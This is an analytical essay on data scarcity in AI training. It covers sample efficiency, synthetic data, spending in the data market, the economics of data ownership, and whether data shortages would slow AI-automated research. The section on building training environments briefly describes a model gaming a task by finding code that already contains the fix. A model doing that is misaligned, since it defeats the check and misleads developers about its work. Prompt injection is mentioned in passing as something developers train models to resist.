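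These results came from ordinary training methods, which were not designed for repeated text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues asked how well a developer could do with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. With the usual settings, a model that reads the same text too often starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting new text. The standard defence is regularisation, in this case weight decay, which keeps shrinking the parameters towards zero so that only those that help fit the data stay large. Kim and colleagues found that the best weight decay was 30 times stronger than usual, and with it the loss kept falling as they enlarged the model.

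They then trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. Suppose one model gives the correct next token a probability of 50% and another gives it 10%. Their losses are 0.69 and 2.30, or 1.50 on average. Averaging the two probabilities gives 30%, for a loss of 1.20. Separately trained models make different mistakes, and a confident mistake by one raises the loss less when the others don't share it.

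Together, these methods could get as much from 200 million tokens as the baseline would get from 5.17 times as many, though that figure is an extrapolation to unlimited compute. Running several models for every answer would also take a lot of compute, but Kim and colleagues trained a single model, an eighth of the ensemble's size, to imitate it and kept 83% of the benefit. The main doubt is scale, since K2-Horizon's largest model used about 75,000 times as many tokens as these experiments. The trend in the experiments suggests the saving would persist with more text.

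Another approach changes what the model has to predict. A diffusion language model learns to fill in tokens hidden at random in a passage, instead of always predicting the next one. Each pass hides different tokens, so the model has something new to predict in the same sentence. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues found that repeated text stayed almost as useful as fresh text for about 100 passes, compared with about four for ordinary models. But diffusion models need much more compute before they overtake ordinary ones, so the advantage appears only when text is scarce and compute is plentiful.

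The BabyLM Challenge is a contest to train a language model on no more than 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by the age of 13. The contest's own tests largely cover grammar and understanding sentences, and the winners of the first round, in 2023, scored higher on them than models trained on trillions of words. Grammar is probably the easiest subject to learn from a small corpus, because nearly every sentence contains examples of it, while a given medical fact might not appear at all. Many teams tried presenting the text in order of difficulty and mostly gained little.

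### Training on text that models write

Models can produce text in almost any amount. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models alone were generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. The difficulty is that a model's writing leaves things out. Suppose that a fact appears in one document in a thousand, and that a model writes a thousand documents with exactly the right frequencies. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is

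$$0.999^{1000} \approx 37\%$$

If a model writes documents that leave out a rare fact, a second model trained only on those documents would never learn it. If the process repeats, rare facts keep disappearing and the text becomes more uniform, which researchers call model collapse. Facts about a rare disease, for example, would be among the first to disappear. Mixing in text written by people largely prevents this.

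Stanford HAI finds no definitive evidence that synthetic text can fully replace human text in pretraining. Mixtures of the two can speed up training five- to tenfold, but the finished model is no better than one trained on enough human text. The evidence is more favourable for later stages of training, where synthetic examples have improved reasoning and the handling of long documents. So K2-Horizon's 10 trillion synthetic tokens may have sped up training but improved the model less than 10 trillion new human-written tokens would have.

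A model learns nothing new about the world from training text it wrote itself, but the text still helps, partly because it can be checked. In reinforcement learning, a program checks each attempt. The result of each check is new information, and the model trains on answers that are better than its average one.

The other part is that ordinary training misses some of what a text contains. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, apparently by Samuel Knoche, describes a method by Yang and colleagues (2025) that finds pairs of related documents in a corpus. A model learns to write the second document of each pair from the first, and then writes new documents for the whole corpus. This can bring out ideas that several documents share, which a model may not connect when it reads them separately. For models with 3 and 6 billion parameters, the new text gave up to about 60% of the improvement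 that 20 times as much real text would have brought.

Synthetic data doesn't have to be language. Knoche also describes an experiment in which Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on 160 million tokens of patterns from simple computer-generated grids, each following a hidden rule. The model then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as one without this initial training. It also did better than a model first trained on ten times as many tokens of web text. The model presumably learned from the grids to look for rules, which is useful for language too.

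### How much less data people need

In June 2026 Dwarkesh Patel argued in *The sample efficiency black hole* that these models are still extraordinarily inefficient learners. A person who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour, 16 hours a day, takes in about 210 million words by age 18, or about 260 million tokens. K2-Horizon's largest model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, almost 60,000 times as many. Patel puts the gap at close to a millionfold, assuming the leading models train on hundreds of trillions of tokens.

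The most common objection is that people don't start from nothing, because evolution has already done much of the training. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold as much information as a trained model. It has about three billion letters, each one of four kinds, so it fits in 750 megabytes. K2-Horizon's 375 billion parameters take up 750 gigabytes at two bytes each, a thousand times more. The genome therefore can't contain anything like a pretrained network, but it could contain a very good design for one, and a good design can save a lot of data. For example, convolution makes image models much more efficient and takes only a few lines of code.

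People also learn through their senses, but the amount of sensory data can't be what makes them learn quickly. Knoche estimates that a child's eyes send the brain about $2.4 \times 10^{15}$ bits by the age of 12, around 15 times the information in a training set of 40 trillion tokens. But Patel and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes both point out that people born blind lack nearly all of this input and are just as intelligent.

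A third possibility is that the brain is simply bigger. It has somewhere between 100 and 150 trillion connections, and Patel guesses that the leading models have about 5 trillion parameters. Larger models do need less data, but the scaling formula puts a limit on the saving. Chinchilla's finite size and finite data add 0.0815 and 0.0752 to its loss. An infinitely large model would have no penalty for size, so it could reach the same total with less data:

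$$\frac{1.4 \text{ trillion}}{T} = \left(\frac{0.0815 + 0.0752}{0.0752}\right)^{1/0.3658} \approx 7.4$$

It would still need about 190 billion tokens, hundreds of times more than a person. Patel, using the original constants, puts the saving at about tenfold and concludes that people are on a different scaling curve. That is right for the training methods behind the formula, but it doesn't rule out better methods that change the curve, as combining regularisation and ensembling does.

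Knoche's best evidence concerns what people already know when they start a new task. Dubey and colleagues (2018) took a simple video game and disguised everything a player would recognise, such as ladders, keys and monsters. People finished the original in under two minutes but took more than twenty to finish the disguised version. A learning program in a similar experiment was hardly affected, because it had no prior knowledge of such objects. A teenager who learns to drive in 20 or 30 hours likewise starts with years of experience of roads, objects and other people.

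Byrnes accepts this but suggests a fairer comparison, in which a program gets the equivalent of 18 years of exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then 30 hours in a real car. No general learning program can learn to drive that way, and if one could, companies would surely have used it to avoid the enormous effort that self-driving cars have taken. Knoche replies that a large enough model would not fit in a car. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, room for about 32 billion small parameters, thousands of times fewer than the brain's connections. This limits what can run in a car, but it doesn't explain why nobody has demonstrated such a learner in a data centre.

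The gap has closed in some narrow settings. EfficientZero V2, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan, beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games after playing each for the equivalent of two hours. It did worst on games that reward long exploration, where a person's general knowledge helps most. Like ensembling and repetition, it saves data by doing more computation on each example.

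### Whether machine learning has found its condenser

Strictly defined, the AI equivalent of Watt's condenser that Lawrence hoped for is a method that trains a model from scratch on much less data and performs as well. Watt's condenser cut coal use two- to fourfold, depending on which engine it is compared with, so the fivefold saving in data that Kim and colleagues estimate would be large enough to qualify.

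Their method also resembles Lawrence's 2016 proposal to average over every plausible setting of a network's parameters. An ensemble is a crude version of this that uses a handful of settings instead of all of them, and it too saves data by using more compute. If it works at full scale, that will support Lawrence's idea.

So far the result covers only small models, and nobody has shown that the leading developers use it. The history of steam suggests why they might not. Lancashire mill owners ignored the more efficient Cornish engine while their coal was cheap. Similarly, developers with trillions of tokens they haven't trained on have little reason to use extra compute to get more from each one. They will have a stronger reason around 2028, if the forecast that training data will run out by then is right.

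Even a fivefold saving would have been too small for the fields Lawrence cared about most. The rare disease in the earlier example, with 600 patient records, needed a saving of about 1,700-fold. Much of the help for such diseases has instead come from models that use more data than ever.

A model pretrained on trillions of tokens can often learn a new notation from one example, or use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its manual once. In a Hacker News discussion of Patel's essay, a commenter argues that this is the fair comparison with a person learning something new, since the person also starts with years of learning. In the first section, one point was enough to determine a straight line once its slope was known. Pretraining can give a model similarly useful prior knowledge in thousands of fields at once.

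Patel says this works only up to a point. An educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language, but AI developers still hire large numbers of experts to demonstrate each professional skill. A model may also attempt every practice task hundreds or thousands of times. Learning from a few examples seems to work best when the new task combines things covered in the model's training, and much less well when the skill is missing from it.

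Rare diseases are a good test of whether better algorithms can stretch limited data, because few patients have each one. *Few shot learning for phenotype-driven diagnosis of patients with rare genetic diseases* (2025) describes SHEPHERD, a system that Alsentzer, Li and colleagues trained on simulated patients and a network of known links between genes, symptoms and diseases. They tested it on real patients, including 465 from an American programme for undiagnosed conditions. Most of the diseases in that group occurred in only one patient, so no algorithm could have learned them from the group's own records.

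General language models have gone further. In *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues connected a language model to medical databases and search tools. Given a description of a patient's symptoms, the system ranked the right disease first in 57% of cases on average. The next best method, a reasoning model without those tools, did so in 33%. In 109 cases that also had genetic data, the system was right in 71%, compared with 53% for Exomiser, an established diagnostic program.

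These results support Lawrence's hope that AI would reach fields with little data, though they come from past cases, some of which may have been in a model's training text. They do not support his account of how it would happen. The disease had few patients, but doctors had written about it in case reports and textbooks, and a model trained on a vast amount of text could use what they wrote. Steam power had no equivalent for most of its history. The closest comparison came later, when a power station could burn coal at the pit and send electricity to a distant mine.

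Whether this counts as a condenser depends on whether the engine is the training algorithm or the finished model. The finished model needs very little additional data at the hospital, because somebody else has already trained it on an enormous amount. But Lawrence was writing about the training algorithm, and by that standard the models people use don't yet have his condenser, because training them still takes enormous amounts of data.

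The difference matters in practice because a pretrained model can supply only what people have recorded. It can recognise a rare disease that doctors have described, but it can't predict which of 600 patients will respond to a new drug if the answer depends on measurements that nobody has taken, or that exist only in those patients' files. A hospital with that problem still needs more data or an algorithm that learns more from each patient.

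## What developers pay for data, and who gains from its scarcity

AI developers can pay experts to produce much of the data they lack, though some data, such as real patient records, can't be produced on demand. Prices and sales in this market give some evidence of how scarce data is compared with algorithms and compute.

### How much developers spend

Nobody has good statistics on how much developers spend on training data in total. *Feeding the machine* (Dzieza and Field, 2025) reports rough estimates from investors and insiders that AI companies spent over $10 billion in 2025, with about five buyers accounting for most of it. Slator's *An Inside Look at the USD 9 Billion Market* gives a lower figure for outside spending, $9.3 billion, even though it covers 2026 and also counts licensed data and software platforms. About $10 billion a year seems a fair guess.

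Much of the money goes to companies that recruit programmers, lawyers, doctors and other experts to write demonstrations, grade models' answers and build reinforcement learning environments:

| Supplier | Revenue | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $614 million | First half of 2026 |
| Handshake | Nearly $1 billion a year | Annual rate during 2026 |
| Surge AI | $1.4 billion | 2025 |
| Scale AI | $870 million, or over $1.4 billion | 2024 |

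The Mercor figure comes from The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, and The Information also reported Handshake's. The Surge AI figure, from Moreau's *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (2026), is less certain. The lower Scale AI figure is from Bloomberg, as quoted by the blogger ddkang in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, and the higher one is from SemiAnalysis.

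Compute costs far more than data. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is about as much as Slator expects everyone to spend on outside data in the whole year.

The gap is smaller if we count data that developers make for themselves. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* mentions guesses that around 20% of compute goes to generating data. Anthropic currently spends almost $40 billion a year on compute, so a fifth would be about $8 billion. ddkang estimates that human data costs more than the compute used to train a leading model. Total compute bills can still be much larger than spending on human data, because most research compute goes to experiments and generating data, and the final training run is a small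 part of the total.

The closest thing to a price for algorithms is the pay of the people who invent them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*, OpenAI is setting aside about $20 billion in extra stock through 2030 to compete for researchers and engineers, and Meta has reportedly offered leading experts deals worth $100 million or more. For $100 million, a developer could instead buy 100,000 practice tasks at $1,000 each.

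But researchers' pay is a poor measure of how scarce good algorithms are. Many researchers work on data, and their value to an employer depends on how much compute they direct. OpenAI expected to spend about $19 billion on research compute in 2026, so someone who made it 1% more productive would save the equivalent of $190 million. The same person would be worth much less to a developer with a small compute budget. Total staff costs are also well below compute costs where accounts are public. By Epoch AI's figures, the Chinese developer MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute and $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai, also Chinese, spent $183 million on research compute and $72 million on staff in the first half of that year.

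### What prices and spending can show

Spending is price times quantity, so a large bill can mean that an input is scarce or cheap enough to use in bulk. Collieries burned huge amounts of coal in Newcomen engines because it cost them almost nothing. Web text has also cost developers very little, and their spending on it doesn't show how much worse their models would be without it.

A small share of spending is just as ambiguous. Suppose that a developer divides its budget between data and compute as well as it can, and that the two combine by the CES formula from earlier, with equal weights. If $p_D$ and $p_C$ are their prices, then

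$$\frac{\text{spending on data}}{\text{spending on compute}} = \left(\frac{p_D}{p_C}\right)^{1-\sigma}$$

If data becomes four times as expensive relative to compute and the elasticity of substitution between them, $\sigma$, is 0.5, the ratio of a developer's data spending to its compute spending doubles, because the developer can't easily replace data with compute. If $\sigma$ is 2, the ratio falls to a quarter of what it was, because the developer switches to compute. Spending on data could therefore be low because data is cheap, or because it is expensive and developers have found a substitute, such as synthetic text.

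Spending on data can grow because prices rise or because developers buy more data, and none of the growth figures here separates the two. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 70% above its revenue for all of 2025, an annual rate about 3.4 times as high. This is close to the fourfold yearly growth in Anthropic's compute spending, and Millidge had guessed in 2025 that spending on data and compute was growing at similar rates. But Mercor took some of its business from a rival, and Surge AI's revenue, about $1.2 billion in 2024, rose much more slowly. Slator expects the whole market to grow only 18% a year.

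How fast suppliers can expand is better evidence of scarcity. Handshake, which began as a job site for college graduates, increased its annualized revenue from AI training from $5–10 million to nearly $1 billion in about a year. If one company can increase its sales that quickly, ordinary expert labour is probably not very scarce, though the rarest kinds may be.

Forecasts have missed much of this. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* describes an internal forecast in which OpenAI's yearly purchases of training data fall from $500 million to $200 million. The forecast probably predates the boom in reinforcement learning environments. By September 2025, Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments alone over the following year.

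Prices are also a poor guide to quality, especially where buyers can't inspect what they get. *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), a report on China's data suppliers by the Chinese business site Huxiu, gives the example of an order worth 5 million yuan that passes through several subcontractors until the people doing the work get 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. The first 5% of that delivery is careful work and the rest is padding. Large developers have responded with ablation tests, in which they train a model with and without one supplier's data and compare the results. They then blacklist suppliers whose data doesn't help. These tests measure a dataset's marginal value directly, which prices can't do, but developers rarely publish the results.

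### How experts and engineers make an environment

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at startups that build reinforcement learning environments. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on technology in China and the United States, gives a worked example in *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, in which a developer wants its model to make better PowerPoint slides. Put together, the two accounts give roughly these steps:

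1. Engineers build a working copy of the software. A simple copy of a website costs around $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost $300,000.
2. People who know the job write tasks, such as turning a short brief into a slide deck. One copy of an application can support hundreds of tasks, and each usually costs $200 to $2,000.
3. Experts decide how to score the results. For a spreadsheet, a program can compare the answer with a correct one. For slides, the supplier might hire management consultants and designers to write a detailed marking scheme.
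4. Testers look for ways to cheat. A model asked to fix a bug may find a later version of the code that already contains the fix, and get full marks without solving anything. Closing such gaps takes many rounds.
5. The supplier checks the difficulty by having a model attempt each task many times. If it never succeeds, another expert may try the task to make sure it is possible.

The last step matters because a model learns by comparing better attempts with worse ones. If it succeeds with probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

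$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A model that solves a task on 2% of attempts has a 73% chance of at least one success to learn from in 64 attempts. At a success rate of 0.1%, the chance is only 6%. Developers therefore want tasks with success rates of at least 2–3%, and may drop a task when the model's success rate reaches about 70%. Suppliers have to keep writing harder tasks as models improve.

Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on compute for each task it trains on. A bad task wastes that money too. Suppose, with invented success rates, that half of all $200 tasks are sound and 90% of all $2,000 tasks are. Including compute, each sound task then costs

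$$\frac{200+2{,}400}{0.5}=\$5{,}200 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{2{,}000+2{,}400}{0.9}\approx\$4{,}900$$

The task that costs ten times as much to buy is slightly cheaper to use. As developers use more compute on each task, they have more reason to pay for good experts.

Reliable tasks are hard to make even in programming, where a computer can run the tests. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), another Huxiu report, states that OpenAI stopped using a well-known set of programming tasks after finding serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 it checked.

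Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for several leading developers. He told Transformer that expert time is the main limit. His company trains models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page. To write realistic tasks, it needs red-teamers, people skilled at attacking systems to find their weaknesses. McIntyre says there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire", and that building environments too quickly produces "slop".

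One founder whom Barber and Denain interviewed says nearly the opposite, that finding experts isn't that hard but managing them and checking their work is. The two may work in different fields. There are far more accountants than first-rate red-teamers, so a company that needs accountants will run short of good managers first. That shortage is also partly a shortage of expert time, since only someone who understands the work can tell whether a contractor did it properly or handed it to a language model.

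### Licences and the price of a pirated book

Developers also pay for text that already exists. Reuters reported in February 2024 that Google had agreed to pay the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year, and the Wall Street Journal reported in May that OpenAI's deal with the publisher News Corp could be worth more than $250 million over five years. These sums are small beside the billions that developers spend on new data. They also cover more than training, because such deals can include fresh material, the right to show it to users and protection from lawsuits.

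The largest known payment for existing text came from a lawsuit. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, or around $3,000 for each of about 480,000 works. The $3,000 is compensation for piracy, not a market price for training on a book. The judge had ruled that June that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, which needs no permission, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic had also bought and scanned printed books, which costs a small fraction of $3,000 a copy.

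If developers had to pay $3,000 for every book's worth of text, a training set of 15 trillion tokens would cost about $350 billion. A book of 100,000 words has about 130,000 tokens, so the rate would be about 2.3 cents a token. Text is cheap partly because of how courts have interpreted the law so far, much as the cost of coal in Cornwall depended on the duty on it.

### Whether the owners of large data stores capture the gains

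Some evidence supports Lawrence's coalfield claim that AI would mainly benefit the companies that already held large amounts of data. Bridgewater, a large hedge fund, tested leading models on document tasks that its own investors considered trivial. According to a blog post by Shisa AI, the models scored around 50%, and stayed below 80% even with instructions from Bridgewater's experts. Bridgewater attributed the limit to judgement that its experts couldn't fully write down. A company with years of records of such judgements has data that a developer can't find on the web.

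Companies with many users can also learn from them. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, can turn its users' activity into training tasks. According to Huxiu's sources, Chinese developers pay 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a single record of a user's actions and around 10,000 yuan for a complete record of someone doing a complex job. One founder, whose application was already profitable, asked a friend at DeepSeek for technical advice, and the friend told him to give up the product and sell the data.

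Other data owners block outside access. Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued the AI search company Perplexity over a shopping tool. Blocked agents can't learn from the site itself, though a supplier can still build an imitation of it for training.

The evidence on who builds the best general models suggests the opposite. Anthropic, like OpenAI, started without a search engine or a social network, yet its revenue reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Meta owns two of the world's largest social networks, yet Big Technology's *Anthropic’s IPO and Our Collective Leap Of Faith* describes its models as inferior to those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Google has enormous data stores and leading models, but it also designs its own chips, so its success doesn't show whether the data or the chips mattered.

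Meta's investment in Scale AI is an even better test. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data supplier and hired its founder. Scale's other customers reportedly stopped working with it, and SiliconANGLE (2025) suggests that this helped Mercor, whose annualized revenue rose from $100 million in March to over $450 million by September. Surge AI was another alternative, with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue and no outside investors, as SiliconANGLE had reported in July. A mine owner who bought the only nearby coalfield could have cut off a rival's fuel, but Meta's rivals hired the same kinds of experts through other companies.

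Suppliers also sell to companies in competing countries. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. Exclusive rights to an environment cost four to five times as much as shared ones. Since about five companies do most of the buying, that premium may only replace the sales the supplier gives up, so it doesn't show that buyers place much extra value on keeping data from their rivals.

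Followers can also learn from the leaders' models. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax illicitly trained on its models' outputs. If so, they got some of the benefit of its expensive data without paying the experts. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model, one that anyone can download, was 6–7 months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity.

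Whether a lag of that kind protects the leader's profits depends on what customers need. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes measures of performance with a maximum, such as the percentage of correct answers, from measures without one, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete. On the first kind, followers eventually catch up even if leaders keep spending much more. The paper calculates that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times more training compute. At that rate, a leader with ten times a follower's compute makes about 30% fewer errors. When the leader gets 10% of answers wrong, the follower gets 14.3% wrong, a gap of 4.3 points. When the leader gets 1% wrong, the gap is only 0.4 points. Many customers would then choose the cheaper model, but those running tasks with hundreds of steps would still pay for fewer errors.

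So the coalfield claim is mostly wrong for general models but more plausible for particular industries. An insurer's claims records or a factory's repair logs may give their owner an advantage that rivals can't quickly buy.

### Three economic results about data

In *A Model of the Data Economy* (2021), the economists Maryam Farboodi and Laura Veldkamp describe a feedback loop. A firm's sales generate data, the data improve its product, and the better product brings more sales. This favours firms that are already large. But in their model firms use data to make predictions, and a prediction can't be better than perfect, so the benefit of more data eventually shrinks. A simple version of the average squared error after $n$ observations is

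$$\text{error} = \sigma_u^2 + \frac{1}{\tau_0 + n\tau}$$

Here $\sigma_u^2$ is the part of the error nobody can predict, $\tau_0$ measures what the firm knew at the start, and $\tau$ measures what each observation adds. With $\tau_0 = 1$ and $\tau = 0.01$, the first 100 customers cut the avoidable error from 1 to 0.5. Going from 1,000 customers to 10,000 cuts it only from 0.09 to 0.01. A new firm may therefore sell at a loss to get its first data, while a very large firm gains little from its next million users. This applies better to user feedback than to skills a model lacks, because the first data about a new skill again reduces error quickly.

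Patrick Bajari and colleagues tested how much data helps with Amazon's own sales forecasts in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (2019). If a category contains $N$ products and the company has $T$ weeks of sales for each, statistical theory suggests that forecast errors should shrink roughly as

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}$$

Forecasts improved as a product's sales history grew, with diminishing returns. Under the formula, going from 25 weeks of history to 100 would halve the second term. But with a few exceptions, adding more products to a category made almost no difference. Forecasts also improved over the years for a given number of products and weeks, which suggests that better models and technology helped too.

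Amazon's wide range of products therefore gave it little advantage in forecasting any one of them. The data that mattered was a long sales history for the product, which a small shop could also have. This result may not carry over to language models, because they learn things from one subject that help with another. But it is a good reason not to measure a company's advantage by the total amount of data it holds.

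Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti ask who should own data in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020). In their model, a firm with data $D$ and labour $L$ produces

$$Y = D^{\eta} L$$

Suppose ten equal firms share their data and $\eta$ is 0.1, an illustrative value. Each firm then has ten times as much data and produces $10^{0.1} \approx 1.26$ times as much with the same workers. Jones and Tonetti find that the economy does better when consumers own the data, because firms that own it may not share it for fear of competitors. Consumers care about their privacy but have no reason to protect one firm from another, so they sell the same data to many firms. A law that banned all sharing would protect privacy but greatly reduce output.

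The argument is persuasive for data that people generate anyway, such as medical records. A patient with a rare disease would gain from letting every serious research group use the record, while the hospital or company that holds it might prefer to keep it private. The argument is weaker for environments and expert demonstrations, which somebody must pay to create. If every rival could immediately use them for free, developers would pay for fewer of them.

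### Who gains from each shortage

Data scarcity makes money for those who control the supply and can't easily be replaced, such as owners of records that nobody can recreate and people with rare skills, like McIntyre's red-teamers. Data suppliers gain less than their revenue suggests. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* reports that contractors receive 60–70% of what Mercor bills. About 91% of Mercor's revenue comes from AI model developers, a small group of customers who could take the work in-house. Still, the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi (2026) reports that Mercor's gross margin rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and that the company expects 46% next year. Investors seem to believe that forecast, since they valued the company at $20 billion in November, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for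 AI Training Platform* (2026).

When good algorithms are scarce, researchers gain, and so does any developer that can keep a new method to itself. Boulton and Watt could do this with a patent, but AI developers rely mainly on secrecy, which is hard to maintain for long. More of the gain therefore probably goes to the researchers and, later, to everyone.

When compute is scarce, chip makers and cloud companies gain, and the compute shortage is currently the easiest to see. In its stock market filing, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic says customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute. It expects to spend $518 billion on infrastructure over the next decade and can't cancel about 80% of that. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, gained more than $1 trillion in market value in 2026.

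Some of Lawrence's coalfield owners have profited greatly from this shortage. Anthropic has committed $111 billion to Google's parent company, Alphabet, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft. As Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* explains, all three also resell Anthropic's models and compete with it, and Amazon and Google are investors. In 2016 these companies seemed likely to profit from AI because of the data they held, but Anthropic is paying them mainly for computing power.

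## Whether a shortage of data would slow AI that does AI research

AI developers are trying to automate the work of inventing better training methods. If they succeed, better AI could do better research, which would in turn produce better AI. Forecasters call this loop a software intelligence explosion if it speeds up without extra chips. The loop could sustain itself if algorithms are the scarce input, because the AI doing the research would produce new ones, but it might stall if the scarce input is data that only people or the physical world can supply.

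### When the loop speeds up

Anson Ho's post for Epoch AI describes the usual model. If $R$ is all the research done so far and $S$ is the compute efficiency of the software, then

$$S = c\,R^{\,r}$$

Doubling total research multiplies efficiency by $2^r$. Suppose that AI does all the research, and that software twice as efficient gets twice as much research out of the same chips. Each doubling of efficiency then takes $2^{1/r-1}$ times as long as the one before. If $r = 2$, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last, so progress accelerates, while if $r = 0.5$, each takes twice as long, so progress slows. The threshold between the two is $r = 1$, and published estimates of $r$ fall on both sides of it.

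A shortage of data could lower $c$, which would slow every doubling by the same factor but not change the acceleration. It could also lower $r$, which would weaken the acceleration and could end it.

Ho leans toward thinking an explosion won't happen, mainly because he expects compute to be a strong limit. But he sees about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold gain in software efficiency within a year.

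### The case that data slows the loop without stopping it

In September 2026 Forethought published an analysis by Tom Davidson, who looked for shortages of data that would stop such an explosion and didn't find one. Davidson starts from the point at which a company's AI systems, working alone, would make as much research progress as its human researchers would without modern AI. People and AI are good at different things, so together they might then supply ten times as much research labour as people alone. If labour accounts for about half of research progress and compute for the other half, software progress speeds up by

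$$10^{0.5} \approx 3 \text{ times}$$

and AI progress as a whole by about two times. Davidson calls these numbers very rough.

The simplest worry is that training sets have grown exponentially and can't keep doing so for much longer. Davidson replies that software progress means getting the same abilities from less compute and less data, so forecasting more of it doesn't assume larger datasets. Researchers can also use the same text in every experiment. This reply is right but incomplete. Some algorithms yield larger savings as training runs grow, which could very plausibly block an intelligence explosion, but Davidson counts that as a shortage of compute.

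Data quality is a more serious problem. Developers have improved their data mostly by drawing on what people already know. They filter out bad text or pay experts for demonstrations. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models. Once AI is better than the best people at a task, nobody can supply a better demonstration. AI would have to produce one by thinking for a long time, which uses scarce compute, or practise on tasks that are easier to check than to solve. Davidson thinks both methods would work but would be harder than paying experts.

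New techniques bring a problem that Davidson calls the "paradigm tax". Today's models understand the Transformer because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. If AI invents a replacement, there will be no such body of writing about it, and a few AI-written papers won't be enough for a model that needs many examples to learn. AI could therefore match people at research on existing techniques and fall behind them again after inventing new ones. It could write its own varied examples, but that takes compute, and synthetic text often teaches less than human text.

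The last part of Davidson's argument, about work outside AI research, depends on the difference between a trained model and the algorithm that trained it. Davidson points to algorithms that work in more than one domain. AlphaZero's algorithm masters both chess and Go, and the Transformer was designed for text but also works for images, sound and robot control. Similarly, people can learn string theory even though human learning evolved for life on the savanna. Davidson expects automated researchers to find an algorithm that needs as few examples as a person does and works on real jobs. They could develop it on programming and mathematics, then check whether it also learns World of Warcraft or specialised accounting software.

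The examples from machine learning show that a learning algorithm can transfer between fields, but they provide little evidence about whether its data efficiency transfers too. AlphaZero and the Transformer work in many fields, but they needed a huge amount of new practice or data in each one. People are much better evidence that data efficiency can transfer, since they learn quickly in fields that didn't exist when the brain evolved.

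Davidson concludes that the loss of human data would slow an intelligence explosion, but he would be surprised if it made one take more than twice as long. He is less confident about the period before AI can match human researchers. AI can learn from plenty of existing code, but there is little data showing good research judgement, and developers may have to record or create examples for most parts of a researcher's job.

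### Whether the handicap is the same at every stage

The claim that progress would still accelerate depends on the shortage slowing every step by about the same factor. In Davidson's example, AI takes 4 months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and 1 month to go from there to superintelligence. If a shortage of data makes each step take 50% longer, they take 6 months and 1.5 months, so the second step still takes a quarter as long as the first.

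Other kinds of handicap behave differently. The table extends the example to a third step that would take a quarter of a month:

| Effect of the data shortage | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 1 month | 0.25 months |
| Every step takes 50% longer | 6 | 1.5 | 0.375 |
| Every step needs one extra month of outside data | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |
| The handicap quadruples at each step | 6 | 6 | 6 |

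A fixed delay lets progress accelerate at first, but no step can take less than a month, so progress would be fast but not explosive. A handicap that grows could cancel the acceleration altogether. In Davidson's example it would have to quadruple with each step, which seems unlikely, but the example assumes a very steep acceleration. With $r = 1.5$, each doubling of efficiency takes 79% as long as the last, so a handicap that grew by 26% per doubling would be enough to cancel the acceleration.

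The handicap from a shortage of data could plausibly grow at first. The first technique that AI invents will still be close to methods people have written about, but the tenth may build on nine others that people never described. Davidson points out that the handicap should shrink later, because an AI that learns as efficiently as a person no longer needs a million tutorials.

A harder problem is that the shortage may lower $r$. Forecasters estimate $r$ by comparing past growth in software efficiency with past growth in research. If some of the growth in efficiency came from using up a stock of good human text, they are crediting research with gains that more research could not repeat. Davidson accepts this reasoning for compute, and says that if progress would have been half as fast without growth in training runs, the estimate of $r$ should be halved.

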